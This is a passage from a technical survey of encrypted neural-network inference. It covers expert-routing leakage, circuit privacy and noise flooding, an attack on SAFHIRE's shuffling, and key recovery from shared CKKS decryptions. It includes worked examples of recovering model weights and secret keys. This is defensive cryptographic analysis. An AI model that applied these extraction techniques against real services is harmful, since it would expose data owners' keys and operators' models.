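BOLT always deletes half the tokens, so the number deleted depends only on the prompt length and reveals nothing else about the prompt. However, the model may lose useful words from a dense prompt and keep useless ones in a wordy prompt.

### Expert routing

In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts can reveal almost all the text the model processes. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, which picks four of 32 experts for each token in each of its 24 layers. They ran 100 million tokens of web text through the model in 32-token chunks and trained a second network to reconstruct the text from the experts chosen. On new text, the second network recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly.

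This is possible because there are so many choices. Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the choices carry up to 206 bits per token, while about 18 bits are enough to identify one token in the model's vocabulary. The attacker in this test saw the choices in all 24 layers and had trained on the same model. Nuriyev and Kulp did not systematically measure how well the attack works on long texts or when some layers are hidden.

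Fan and colleagues exclude access-pattern leakage, which is information revealed by which parts of memory a server reads, from their threat model. This matters little for their encrypted Llama, because the model uses the same weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses different weights for different tokens, so the same exclusion could leave the text exposed.

The number of tokens sent to each expert can reveal information about the input. *CipherGenome* (Yang and Liu, 2026) describes a genetic model with public weights. The client runs the attention layers and chooses the experts, then sends encrypted tokens to the servers that hold them. The servers cannot read the tokens, but the counts alone were enough to identify the source organism among 16 groups 54.9% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random guessing.

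Yang and Liu reduced the attack's success rate to 8.9% by padding every expert's batch to the size of the largest in the same layer. Padding increased the time for a 1,024-token sequence from 6.85 to 8.23 seconds. The servers still see the size of the largest batch in each layer, which may explain why the attack remained slightly better than chance.

SecMoE selects the expert under encryption, so the server performs the same operations whichever expert the token is routed to. Running every expert and keeping one result would also hide the choice, but it would lose the speed advantage of having separate experts.

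Shen and colleagues compared the two approaches on inputs of eight tokens. For a small model with 128 experts, SecMoE took 2.52 minutes on a fast network, while BumbleBee, an earlier protocol that ran all the experts, took 9.76 minutes. For a larger model with 32 experts, the times were almost equal, at 7.37 and 7.88 minutes. Part of SecMoE's gain comes from a faster way to compute the activation function.

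SecMoE selects one expert per token in these tests, whereas gpt-oss-20b uses four. Hiding gpt-oss-20b's choices would require the server to select and run four encrypted experts for each token, which would reduce the advantage over running every expert.

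## Weights leaking through the noise in returned ciphertexts

The server sends its encrypted result to the client, who holds the secret key and can read everything in the ciphertext, including the noise. That noise depends on the weights, so the client can learn them even when a random mask hides every number it decrypts.

### How the noise reveals the weights

Ordinary encryption security protects the client from people who do not have the key. As Kluczniak (2024) stresses in *Circuit Privacy for FHEW/TFHE-Style Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Practice*, it does not protect the server, because the client, who might learn about the server's computation, has the key.

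The toy scheme shows the problem once it has more room for noise. Suppose it multiplies messages by 64 instead of 16 and works modulo 4096, so it tolerates noise below 32. The client encrypts its input (3, 5) with errors of 4 and −3. The server applies the weights 2 and −1 and subtracts the mask 15, which gives 1 − 15 = −14, or 50 modulo 64. The noise becomes 2·4 − 1·(−3) = 11.

When the client removes the key's contribution, it gets 64·50 + 11 = 3211. It rounds this to find its share, 50, and has 11 left over. The mask makes the 50 random but does not affect the 11, because the server subtracts a multiple of 64.

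The client drew the errors 4 and −3 itself, and the noise in the returned ciphertext is 11, so it knows that 4w₁ − 3w₂ = 11. On its next query it draws errors of 1 and 2, and the returned noise is 0, so w₁ + 2w₂ = 0. Solving the two equations gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The client has followed the protocol throughout, and the calculation works for any inputs and masks.

The example leaves out several complications, none of which makes the noise independent of the weights. It ignores the first number in the ciphertext, which gives the client another equation unless the server re-randomises it. Real ciphertexts pack thousands of numbers into polynomials, so each leftover value mixes many errors and weights, and moving values within a ciphertext adds more noise. A neuron with 500 inputs has 500 unknown weights, so the client needs more equations, although every returned coefficient can supply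 one. If the server multiplies ciphertexts together, the noise also depends on the encrypted values, and the equations become harder to solve.

### What circuit privacy requires

Cryptographers call the server's computation a circuit. A scheme has circuit privacy if the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the circuit except its result. The standard definition, from Gentry, requires a simulator that receives only the public key and the result. The simulator must produce ciphertexts with almost the same distribution as the server's, so that even someone who holds the secret key can't reliably tell them apart.

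"Almost the same" means that the statistical distance is small. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

University of Toronto's *Lecture 7* explains that a simulator cannot simply encrypt the result afresh, because the circuit determines the noise in the server's ciphertext, while a fresh ciphertext has newly sampled noise. In the toy example, the leftover values from fresh ciphertexts would not fit any pair of weights.

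The server cannot stop the leak just by adding a fresh encryption of zero, because this re-randomises the ciphertext's first number but only adds a little new noise to the old noise. If the old noise is 11 and the new noise is between −3 and 3, the client sees a value from 8 to 14 and can average out the new noise over many queries.

### Noise flooding

In noise flooding, the server adds random noise so large that the original noise no longer matters. Suppose it draws a whole number uniformly from −2⁴⁰ to 2⁴⁰. If the original noise is 0, the total falls in this range, and if it is 11, the total falls in the same range moved up by 11. The two ranges share all but 11 values at each end, and every shared value is equally likely in both cases. The statistical distance is therefore

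11 / (2·2⁴⁰ + 1) ≈ 2⁻³⁷·⁵,

or about one in 200 billion. With noise between −20 and 20, it would be 11/41, or 27%.

This figure covers a single noise value. If a ciphertext has 4,096 coefficients and clients send a million queries, the bound grows to about 2%, so a busy service needs more flooding. In general, the server needs flooding noise of about B·2ᵏ to hide noise of up to B with a statistical distance of about 2⁻ᵏ.

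The result must still decrypt correctly despite the noise. With flooding noise of up to 2⁴⁰, the toy scheme would have to multiply messages by more than 2⁴¹ instead of 64, and would need a much larger modulus. A larger modulus weakens the encryption unless the ciphertexts also grow. Kluczniak estimates that flooding would require a modulus of over 110 bits in TFHE-type schemes, which typically use 32 to 54 bits.

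### Sanitizing a ciphertext

Sanitization turns a ciphertext into one whose distribution depends only on the message inside. Flooding is one way to do this, but other methods need much less noise.

Bootstrapping alone does not stop the leak, because the noise in the new ciphertext still depends on the old ciphertext. Ducas and Stehlé therefore proposed a method, nicknamed the washing machine, that alternates bootstrapping with adding small amounts of fresh noise. If one cycle brings any two ciphertexts of the same message to within a statistical distance of 1/2, then k cycles bring them to within 2⁻ᵏ. If each cycle achieves 2⁻¹⁰ instead, eight cycles are enough for 2⁻⁸⁰. The noise doesn't build up, because bootstrapping reduces it in every cycle.

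Ducas and Stehlé suggested 8 to 16 cycles for the FHEW scheme, but warned that this was a rough estimate. Kluczniak later found that their parameters did not leave enough room for correct decryption and so could not provide circuit privacy.

Bourse, del Pino and colleagues (2016), in *FHE Circuit Privacy Almost for Free*, randomise the computation itself. In the scheme they use, the server splits a number into multiples of 1, 2, 4 and so on before multiplying a ciphertext by it. Normally the split is fixed, so 3 is always 1 + 2. If the multiples can be larger or negative, 3 can also be 4 − 1 or 3·1. The server picks one of these splits at random and adds a little noise, so the total noise hardly depends on the number. This avoids flooding and bootstrapping, but the result covers only shallow circuits.

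Kluczniak applied the same idea inside bootstrapping, so a single pass sanitizes a ciphertext. This pass takes 0.9 to 1.3 seconds at a statistical distance of about 2⁻⁸⁰, compared with 0.14 to 0.27 seconds for ordinary bootstrapping. The washing machine was 1.56 to 7.88 times slower than Kluczniak's method.

Each of these ciphertexts holds one number, so sanitizing ten class scores would take about ten seconds, which may be acceptable for a final answer. Sanitizing the 802,816 numbers from ResNet-18's first layer would take more than eight days without parallel processing. The method therefore does not suit hybrid protocols that return every layer's results.

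Costache, Nürnberger and Silde (2023) argue that the BGV scheme can provide circuit privacy without flooding. Their guarantee is computational, meaning that it holds against clients with realistic computing power, whereas a small statistical distance protects the server against any client.

### Malformed keys and ciphertexts

Most of these methods assume that the client generates its keys and ciphertexts properly. *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE from Information-Theoretic Principles* (Döttling and Dujmovic, 2022) calls the guarantee under this assumption semi-honest circuit privacy. Malicious circuit privacy also covers malformed keys and ciphertexts.

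A malicious client can defeat flooding by using errors much larger than the protocol allows. Suppose it encrypts its first input with an error of 2³⁸ and its second with no error. Before flooding, the returned ciphertext then has noise of 2³⁹ if the first weight is 2 and no noise if it is 0. Adding flooding noise of up to 2⁴⁰ leaves a statistical distance of about 1/4 between the two cases, so the client could tell them apart after a few dozen queries.

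The definition of security against a malicious client must specify which input a malformed ciphertext represents. It requires that an extractor with unlimited computing power can find such an input from the client's key and ciphertext, and that a simulator given only the result for that input can imitate the server's reply.

The server can require a zero-knowledge proof that the client formed its keys and ciphertexts correctly. The parties need a common reference string if the client sends this proof in a single message. Ostrovsky, Paskin-Cherniavsky and Paskin-Cherniavsky avoided the reference string in 2014. Their client sends extra encrypted information about how it made the ciphertext, which the server uses to ensure that its reply to a malformed ciphertext is unrelated to the circuit.

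Döttling and Dujmovic instead limit how much information the reply can carry. Suppose the client has encrypted a bit and should receive one of two values depending on that bit. The server draws two long random strings and selects one under encryption. It then compresses the encrypted string into a ciphertext barely longer than one string. No matter how the client formed its key, this ciphertext is too short to hold both strings. The server masks each value with a different string, so the client can recover at most one value. A type of garbled circuit extends the method from this choice to any function.

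Malicious circuit privacy applies to a single encrypted computation. It does not stop a client from altering its share between layers, as in the MUSE attack.

### What implementations leave out

Juvekar and colleagues proposed two ways to provide circuit privacy in GAZELLE: flooding, and a joint decryption protocol that reveals only the decrypted number to the client. Riazi, Samragh and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *XONN* that the GAZELLE implementation included neither, so its published running times were too low for a fair comparison.

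Riazi and colleagues, who designed the competing system XONN, estimated that flooding would increase GAZELLE's modulus from 60 to 180 bits and the number of coefficients from 2,048 to 8,192. The encrypted part would take 3 to 3.6 times as long. Because GAZELLE spends most of its time on other work, the total time would rise less, from 0.81 to between 1.16 and 1.27 seconds on a digit-recognition network, and from 12.9 to between 15.48 and 16.25 seconds on a CIFAR-10 network. They used the lower estimates when comparing GAZELLE with XONN.

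Circuit privacy is still uncommon, and its absence is easy to overlook. In 2024, Kluczniak knew of few implementations that provided it natively. Unless the server sanitizes the final output, the client of a fully encrypted system can learn more than that output. Biswas and colleagues leave out this condition when they compare several kinds of private inference and state that the client learns only the final output.

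### Circuit privacy for CKKS

CKKS does not fit Gentry's definition, because decryption returns the result plus an error. A simulator that knows only the exact result cannot reproduce an error that depends on the circuit. *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Kluczniak and Santato, 2025) is the first formal study of this case and replaces the simulator with a guessing game.

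The attacker chooses an input and two circuits whose exact results on that input are equal. The attacker also knows the random choices used to generate the keys and ciphertexts, so it can compute the secret key. The server runs one of the circuits, and the attacker tries to tell from the returned ciphertext which one it ran.

For example, the circuits x² and x² + 10x − 100 both return 100 when x is 10. If the encrypted input has an error of 0.01, the server computes on 10.01. The first circuit then returns 100.2001 and the second 100.3001 (ignoring the errors that multiplication adds). The attacker knows the input error, so it can work out both values in advance and tell which circuit the server used.

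Kluczniak and Santato's solution is to add a fresh encryption of zero and then flood the result with normally distributed noise. For λ bits of security and n coefficients, the standard deviation of this noise is

8·√(n·2^λ)·T,

where T is the largest error that any permitted circuit could produce. The server cannot base the flooding on the circuit it actually runs, because the amount of noise would then reveal something about that circuit.

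At 128-bit security, they calculate that inference needs between 85.5 bits of added noise for the smallest model they consider and 127.5 bits for one with depth 3 and width 256. If each multiplication uses 40 bits of the modulus, as in the earlier HE-MAN example, 127.5 bits of noise takes up about as much of the modulus as three extra multiplications, which is a large share in a shallow computation.

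The required noise cannot be reduced much without losing security. Kluczniak and Santato give an efficient attack that uses pairs of polynomials like the two above, and it succeeds too often unless the added noise grows exponentially with λ. This lower bound applies to flooding with normally distributed noise and does not rule out a different kind of sanitization for CKKS.

They also argue that encrypting the model under its owner's key does not reduce the need for flooding, contrary to common belief. When the owner helps to decrypt the result, as in Sperling and Kulkarni's SONNI, the owner's partial decryption needs essentially the same amount of noise.

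### The attack on SAFHIRE's shuffled responses

Biswas and colleagues argue that their system, SAFHIRE, makes it practically impossible to reconstruct the model because it shuffles each layer's results before the client decrypts them. They also claim that the ciphertext noise and the shuffling together can provide differential privacy.

Differential privacy limits how much an output depends on one part of the data. For two neighbouring inputs, x and x′, and any set S of outputs, it requires

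Pr[output for x is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[output for x′ is in S] + δ.

Small values of ε and δ mean strong privacy. If each number in a list already has some privacy of this kind, shuffling the list can strengthen it. Biswas and colleagues' theorem shows that the shuffled results are private, provided that the noise already makes each number private.

*Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows that this condition fails whenever SAFHIRE decrypts correctly. SAFHIRE uses whole-number weights and inputs, so its results lie on a grid with known spacing. Correct decryption requires the noise to be less than half that spacing, so the client can remove it completely by rounding to the nearest grid point.

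Suppose a layer can produce 1 for one input and 2 for another, with noise below 0.5 in magnitude. Let S be all numbers between 0.5 and 1.5. The first input always produces a number in S and the second never does, so (ε, δ)-differential privacy requires 1 ≤ e^ε·0 + δ. Then δ must be at least 1, which guarantees no privacy.

Even a valid guarantee of this kind would protect the input rather than the weights, because it compares two inputs to the same model. Weight privacy requires that a client cannot distinguish two models given the same input.

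The attack uses d + 1 queries for a layer with d inputs. Consider three neurons with weights (2, −1), (1, 1) and (0, 3), and no biases. The client enters (1, 0) and gets a shuffled, noisy list such as (0.9, −0.2, 2.3). It rounds and sorts the list to get 0, 1 and 2, the neurons' first weights. Entering (0, 1) gives their second weights, −1, 1 and 3. If the layer has biases, each rounded value is a weight plus its neuron's bias, and an all-zero query gives the sorted biases.

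Kim and Lee tested the attack on a SAFHIRE-style ResNet-20, which has 21 convolutional layers and about 270,000 weights. They recovered every sorted list without error using 5,712 encrypted queries. They used the Concrete encryption library, whereas Biswas and colleagues wrote their own implementation in Julia. Simulations gave the same result for eight larger image networks and a vision transformer.

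The figure of 5,712 assumes that the server keeps the same secret order while the client probes a layer. SAFHIRE's description suggests that the order changes, because every inference request starts a new session with a new order. Changing the order slows the attack but does not prevent it. From the second layer on, the client would see a random column with each query, including some it had already seen. Kim and Lee calculate that the widest layer would need about 5,400 queries instead of 577. By the same formula, the whole network would need about 50,000, although a client could probe all the layers during each request.

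The attack does not recover the complete weight matrix. In the example, the client learns a list of the neurons' first weights and a list of their second weights, but not that 2 and −1 belong to the same neuron. From the second layer on, it also does not know which input each list belongs to. In general, it cannot separate the weights from the biases.

The client can easily get some of the missing information in the first layer, where the server does not reorder the inputs. If the client can enter (1, 10), the three neurons return −8, 11 and 30. For whole-number weights between −4 and 5, these can only be 2 − 10, 1 + 10 and 0 + 30, which reveals all three pairs of weights. Biswas and colleagues accept that a client can learn the first layer's weights up to the order of the neurons. Hiding that order offers little protection, since Li and colleagues built working copies of language models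 from reordered weights.

For later layers, Kim and Lee get a separate list for each input, not just the overall histogram that Biswas and colleagues expected. These lists are enough to identify a model. Kim and Lee used them to distinguish all 190 pairs among 20 networks that differed only in their random training seed, and to correctly match all 15 fine-tuned networks to their parent models.

The lists were less useful for copying a model. At 5,000 queries, adding information from the lists raised a copy's accuracy from 71.6% to 74.7%. But adding information from an unrelated model raised it to 74.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on the target's secrets.

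Biswas and colleagues suggest that a server could add more noise and accept some loss of accuracy. In Kim and Lee's tests, noise at 100 times the limit for correct decryption left ResNet-20's accuracy at 82.2%, but the attacker still identified all 20 models. At 1,000 times the limit, the attacker identified only one model, but accuracy fell to 59%. A client can also repeat its queries to average out some of the noise.

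Random masks would stop this attack, but the client could no longer compute ReLU on its own, which is how SAFHIRE saves time. The server would also have to flood or sanitize the masked ciphertexts to keep their noise from revealing the weights.

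## Security of approximate homomorphic encryption when results are shared

Ciphertext noise can reveal the model's weights to the client, and in CKKS it can also expose the client's secret key. CKKS leaves part of the noise in the decrypted answer. If the client shares that answer with someone who has the ciphertext, that person may be able to recover the key and every input the client has encrypted under it.

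### How a revealed answer exposes the key

The standard test for encryption is IND-CPA (indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack). The attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one and tries to guess which it is. A scheme passes if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance. CKKS passes, but the attacker in this test sees only public keys and ciphertexts, never a decrypted result.

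Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 97 and the client's secret key is s = 7. To encrypt the message 20, the client draws a = 10 and an error of 2, and computes b = 10·7 + 20 + 2 = 92. The ciphertext is (10, 92). CKKS decrypts it by subtracting 10·7 from 92, which gives 22. If the client publishes 22, anyone who has the ciphertext can recover the key without knowing that the original message was 20. They compute 92 − 22 = 70, which equals 10s, so s = 7.

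An exact scheme would round the error away and return 20. The attacker would then compute 92 − 20 = 72, which is 10s plus an unknown error, and that error protects the key.

Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, showed that the attack works on real CKKS. There, a, b and s are polynomials with thousands of coefficients, but a single revealed result often gives the attacker enough equations to find the whole key. The main complication is that libraries convert the decrypted polynomial into ordinary decimal numbers, so the attacker has to convert them back. This works as long as the rounding error in each coefficient stays below one half.

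Li and Micciancio attacked the libraries HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE after typical encrypted computations, such as the variance of a dataset or an approximation of the logistic function. They used keys with 65,536 coefficients, which offered well over 256 bits of security by the usual estimates. In most settings they recovered the key in all 100 runs. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, mostly to generate keys and do the encrypted computation. The attack failed mainly with very large numbers, where the conversion lost the last digits.

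The attack is consistent with the original security proof for CKKS, which established IND-CPA security. Li and Micciancio concluded that approximate schemes need a stronger definition.

### The IND-CPA-D game

Their definition, IND-CPA-D, adds decrypted results to the IND-CPA test. An attacker plays against a referee:

1. The referee generates the keys, gives the attacker the public and evaluation keys, and secretly chooses "left" or "right".
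2. The attacker submits a pair of messages. The referee encrypts the left or the right one, according to its choice, and returns the ciphertext.
3. The attacker names a function and some earlier ciphertexts. The referee runs the function on them under encryption and returns the new ciphertext. It also applies the function to the left and right messages and records both results.
4. The attacker asks the referee to decrypt one of these ciphertexts. The referee does so only if the left and right values on record are equal.
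5. The attacker repeats these requests in any order, choosing each one after seeing the earlier replies, and finally guesses "left" or "right".

The scheme is secure if, for every efficient attacker,

|Pr[guess is "right" when the choice is right] − Pr[guess is "right" when the choice is left]|

is negligible. The equality rule in step 4 excludes trivial wins, since different exact results would give away the referee's choice under any scheme. The attacker also cannot submit ciphertexts of its own making, as the server does in a reaction attack.

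An attacker can win this game without finding the key. Suppose it submits the left messages x = 0 and y = 0 and the right messages x = 100 and y = 10,000, then asks for x² − y. The exact result is 0 for both pairs, so the referee decrypts. If the encryption of x has an error of 0.01 and that of y has none, the left result is 0.01² = 0.0001, while the right result is 100.01² − 10,000 = 2.0001. The attacker can tell from the size of the error which pair the referee chose.

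Li and Micciancio prove that IND-CPA-D is equivalent to IND-CPA for an exact scheme that always decrypts correctly, because the attacker knows the messages and the function and can compute every permitted answer itself. With an approximate scheme, the attacker cannot predict the error in the decrypted result. They also show that security can depend on how many results are revealed. For any fixed k of at least two, they construct an artificial scheme that is secure when the attacker sees k decryptions and completely broken when it sees k + 1.

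### Flooding the decrypted value

The usual fix is for the key holder to add random noise to the decrypted value before revealing it, which hides its key from everyone else. A server can use the same technique, called noise flooding, to hide its weights from the key holder.

Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, worked out how much noise to add to decrypted results so that they can be shared securely. In this setting, differential privacy means that the output hardly depends on whether the noise is added to the exact result or to CKKS's approximate result. If the outputs look alike, the attacker could have produced the reply on its own by adding noise to the exact result, which it already knows. Seeing decryptions then gives the attacker nothing new, so IND-CPA security is enough.

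Let t be the largest possible error in each of the n numbers in a result, σ the standard deviation of the added noise, and q the number of results revealed. The analysis uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For two normal distributions with the same σ and centres t apart, it is t²/(2σ²). Divergences add up across numbers and across results, even when the attacker bases each request on earlier replies, so the total is at most qnt²/(2σ²). The statistical distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, which gives

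statistical distance ≤ √(qn)·t / (2σ).

In the toy example, where the error is at most 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 200, revealing one number gives a distance of at most 0.5%. Revealing 100 numbers raises this bound to 5%, because it grows with the square root of q, the number of results revealed. To keep the same protection for 100 times as many results, the client needs ten times as much noise.

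Some growth is unavoidable, because an attacker who gets the same ciphertext decrypted many times can average out fresh noise. Li and Micciancio suggested deriving the noise from the ciphertext itself, so that repeated requests return the same value. *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*, by Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, showed that this adds no protection. The attacker multiplies the ciphertext by one, two, three and so on, requests the decryption of each multiple, divides each reply by its multiplier and averages the results. Each multiple is a different ciphertext, so it gets different noise.

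### What flooding costs in precision

Each extra bit of noise wipes out about one binary digit of the answer. Li and colleagues calculated how many bits of noise flooding adds to what the ciphertext already contains, for results of up to 32,768 numbers:

| Statistical security | 1 result revealed | 1,024 results | 32,768 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 73.8 | 78.8 | 81.3 |
| 64 bits | 41.8 | 46.8 | 49.3 |
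| 32 bits | 25.8 | 30.8 | 33.3 |

Designers usually aim for 128 bits of security because attackers may get faster computers or better algorithms. Neither helps an attacker tell two almost identical distributions apart, so Li and colleagues argue that a lower level of statistical security can be acceptable. The choice of level depends on how often the system will run, since each new key gives attackers another chance.

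Whether a system can tolerate the flooding noise depends on the precision of its library and the precision the application needs. If the library computes with 64 bits and the application needs 32, at most 32 bits remain for the flooding and the ordinary CKKS error together. That allows only about 32 bits of statistical security, which Li and colleagues consider too low for most uses. An application that needs 16 bits could reach about 64 bits of statistical security. Many neural networks work at such low precision, so inference can tolerate flooding better than most numerical work. A library that computes with 128 bits allows much stronger protection.

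Better proofs could reduce the required noise only to a limited extent. Li and colleagues' proof uses about κ/2 bits of Gaussian noise for κ bits of security, and their attack on weakly flooded CKKS shows that at least about κ/4 bits are necessary, apart from a term that depends on n.

### The dispute over average-case noise

The formula requires t to be an upper limit on the error, and worst-case limits are usually well above the typical error. When a program adds 100 ciphertexts with independent errors of about 2, positive and negative errors partly cancel, so the total error is typically about 2·√100 = 20, while the worst case is 200. Some libraries use the smaller, average-case estimate to preserve precision.

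Guo and colleagues exploit the assumption that the errors are independent. Their attacker adds a ciphertext to itself repeatedly. With an error of 2 and 100 copies, the total error is 200, but the client expects 20 because it assumes the errors partly cancel, and it might add flooding noise of 15. If the message is zero, the attacker sees 215, divides by 100 to get 2.15, and rounds to the original error of 2. It can then remove the error from the ciphertext and solve for the key.

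If a client adds many times the estimated noise, the attacker can still succeed by using more copies. Guo and colleagues tested this on OpenFHE, a widely used library, which multiplied its noise estimate by about 113,500 in their setting. They used 2⁵⁷ copies, which takes 57 additions because each one doubles the total. After division by 2⁵⁷, the flooding noise left an error of about 0.1 per coefficient, small enough to round away. They recovered the key from a single revealed result in all 100 runs. Preparing the ciphertext took under three seconds, and finding the key took about a minute.

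In that experiment, the client estimated the noise for the same function that the attacker ran. In another, the client measured the noise for 15 copies and the attacker used 2⁴⁵ copies. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who shares decrypted results should use worst-case noise estimates. The attacker doesn't need to forge ciphertexts, because the IND-CPA-D game permits adding a ciphertext to itself.

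Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures*, defend the use of average-case estimates against a semi-honest attacker who sees everything an honest party saw but did not choose the computations. They assume the inputs are fresh, independent ciphertexts that are not reused in other computations. Average-case estimates are accurate under these conditions, and flooding with as much noise as the ciphertext already contains loses only one bit of precision, but security falls as the client reveals more results. They estimate this decline so that operators can decide when to change keys, and suggest that losing 10 or 15 bits from a 256-bit security level may be acceptable. They do not recommend a particular amount of noise.

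These results may not carry over directly to neural networks. Apart from fresh ciphertexts, they cover only computations that add the outputs of separate parts that share no inputs, or multiply two such sums. The neurons in a network's last hidden layer normally all depend on the same input, so their errors may be related even when everyone is honest.

Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) see considerable confusion about how to set up CKKS securely for a given application. Their application-aware definition limits the attacker to computations that the application has declared in advance, so the client can choose the noise for those computations instead of for everything the library can run. An attack that runs 2⁴⁵ additions when the client prepared for 15 falls outside this definition.

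This approach suits inference, because a service runs the same network for every query and never needs to add 2⁵⁷ copies of a ciphertext. But the declaration has to say which inputs may be related, since adding 100 ciphertexts can produce an error of 20 or 200 depending on whether they are. Someone also has to enforce the declaration, because a client cannot tell from a ciphertext how the server produced it and, if the weights are secret, cannot measure the network's noise. Bergamaschi and colleagues mention proofs of correct computation and secure enclaves as ways to do this. Without such a safeguard, a client that reveals results to the server should use a worst-case limit on the error. An average-case estimate is easier to justify when the recipient had no influence on the computation or its inputs.

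### Exact schemes that sometimes decrypt wrongly

The equivalence between IND-CPA and IND-CPA-D for exact schemes depends on correct decryption. In the exact toy scheme used earlier, with key 7 and messages multiplied by 16, the ciphertext (500, 478) encrypts 3 with an error of 2. Adding five copies should give 15, but the error grows to 10, above the limit of 8, so the client decrypts 16. An attacker who sees this wrong answer learns that the original error was more than 8/5 = 1.6. With an error of 1, the client would have decrypted 15. By trying different numbers of copies, the attacker can narrow down the error and then remove it, as it does with CKKS.

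Bergamaschi and colleagues report that Cheon, Choe and others used decryption failures to attack BFV, and that the attack also applies to BGV and TFHE. Implementations of these exact schemes had failed much more often than the equivalence proof allows. Preventing the attack requires larger parameters, which make failures negligibly rare for every computation the attacker can request, including computations on related inputs. Implementers of exact schemes therefore face the same choice between worst-case and average-case estimates.

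### A machine-checked bound

In August 2026, Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, published a computer-checked proof of the flooding argument. They proved that an attacker who sees q decryptions wins the IND-CPA-D game with probability at most

β + √(qn) / (2γ),

where β is the limit on winning the ordinary IND-CPA game, and γ is the standard deviation of the flooding noise divided by the error limit.

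The difficult part was proving a bound that grows only with the square root of q. An ordinary proof replaces one decryption at a time and adds up the losses, so its bound grows in proportion to q. For 1,024 results, the client would then need 32 times as much noise (five more bits) for the same guarantee as under the square-root bound. Lee and colleagues track KL divergences throughout the attacker's interaction with the referee and convert them to a statistical distance only at the end. They also prove that this is valid when the attacker chooses its requests as it goes along.

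The formula also shows what the security levels in the table mean. With 1,024 results of 32,768 numbers each and 46.8 bits of flooding, the added term is about one in 42 billion, or 2⁻³⁵. Li and colleagues call this level 64 bits because their measure of security squares the advantage of an attacker who always makes a guess, so 64 bits does not mean that the attacker's advantage is only 2⁻⁶⁴.

The theorem does not yet cover a complete CKKS system. It assumes that the error always stays within a limit, whereas in CKKS the error can exceed that limit with a small probability. Lee and colleagues also have not yet verified that CKKS satisfies IND-CPA and the theorem's other conditions. The theorem does not justify flooding based on an average-case error estimate, because an attacker can push the error above that estimate.

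### What the libraries do

Li and Micciancio told most of the library developers about their attack in October 2020, and the developers responded in different ways. In *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*, Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020) reviewed the early countermeasures and added an extension to their own library, HEaaN.

Li and colleagues reported that by 2022 HElib added noise by default, but only as much as its worst-case error limit. HEAAN and Lattigo reserved ordinary decryption for the key holder and provided a separate function for results to be shared, with the developer choosing the amount of noise or rounding. PALISADE added noise automatically but based the amount on the error it measured in each result. Li and colleagues broke this method with the x² − y example. In one setting, the revealed values were about 125 times as large for the right-hand messages as for the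 left-hand ones.

Guo and colleagues describe OpenFHE, PALISADE's successor, as the first major library to claim to use the amounts of noise derived from differential privacy, though it combined them with estimates that were not worst-case. Microsoft's SEAL did not allow users to share decrypted results. HElib had not adopted the new amounts, but because it tracked worst-case noise, recovering a key took millions of decryptions. A developer who set the noise limit by hand could lose this protection.

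These descriptions date from 2022 and 2024, and later versions may behave differently, so a developer should check the decryption settings of the version in use. A general security level does not show whether a decrypted result is safe to publish. For example, openfhe.R, an R package described in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026), uses a 128-bit level by default, which measures only how hard the encryption is to break from ciphertexts and public keys.

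### When inference is affected

This attack on a client's key requires both a ciphertext and information about the error in its decrypted value. In ordinary encrypted inference, the server has the ciphertext, but only the client sees the decrypted answer. A client that keeps the answer private and hides its reaction from the server is therefore not exposed to this attack and does not need to flood the answer with noise.

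If a client sends its raw scores back to the server, perhaps in a bug report or for quality control, the server could recover the client's key and read earlier queries encrypted under it. The same could happen if the client publishes the scores, even years later, if the server has kept the ciphertext. Using a new key for each query would limit the damage to the query whose result the client revealed.

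Publishing only a rounded score or a class label reveals much less, because the error usually doesn't change the published result. The exceptions are results close to a boundary. If the client rounds to the nearest ten, 22 becomes 20 and reveals nothing about the error, but a true result of 24 with an error of 2 becomes 30 instead of 20. An attacker who can choose the inputs or the computation can create such cases deliberately, so rounding protects the key only if the system keeps results away from the boundaries.

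Hybrid protocols do not automatically create this problem. Their clients decrypt many intermediate values, but the server never sees the decrypted numbers.

The risk is greatest when several organisations encrypt data under the same key. Li and Micciancio describe hospitals that upload encrypted patient records to a cloud service, which answers approved statistical queries. An investigator at one hospital who sees the ciphertexts and a decrypted answer could recover the key and read every hospital's records. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* gives a similar example in which data owners jointly train a model and each receive the unencrypted model.

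Splitting the key among the organisations does not solve the problem, because the recipient of a decrypted result still sees its error. In the protocols Narasimhan describes, fitting a statistical model takes many rounds, and each round reveals a decrypted CKKS value to one or more parties. A party that holds the whole key gains nothing by attacking it, but when the key is split, the recipient does not have it and could try to recover it from the results, so every round counts towards q. The partial decryptions that the parties exchange also need flooding because, as Bergamaschi and colleagues note, the noise in them contains information about the key.

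## Which function is computed when arithmetic is inexact

CKKS adds a small error to its answers, and protocols based on secret sharing are also inexact. Shares are whole numbers, while a trained network works with decimals, so designers keep only a fixed number of digits after the point. Many also replace nonlinear functions such as ReLU with polynomials. The function a service deploys therefore differs slightly from the one its owner trained.

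The ideal functionality has to name the deployed function. Suppose the owner of the toy neuron replaces ReLU with

p(y) = y²/8 + y/2 + 1/4,

which stays within 0.25 of ReLU for every y from −4 to 4. For the weights (2, −1) and the input (1, 4), the linear result is −2. ReLU turns this into 0, but p(−2) is −0.25.

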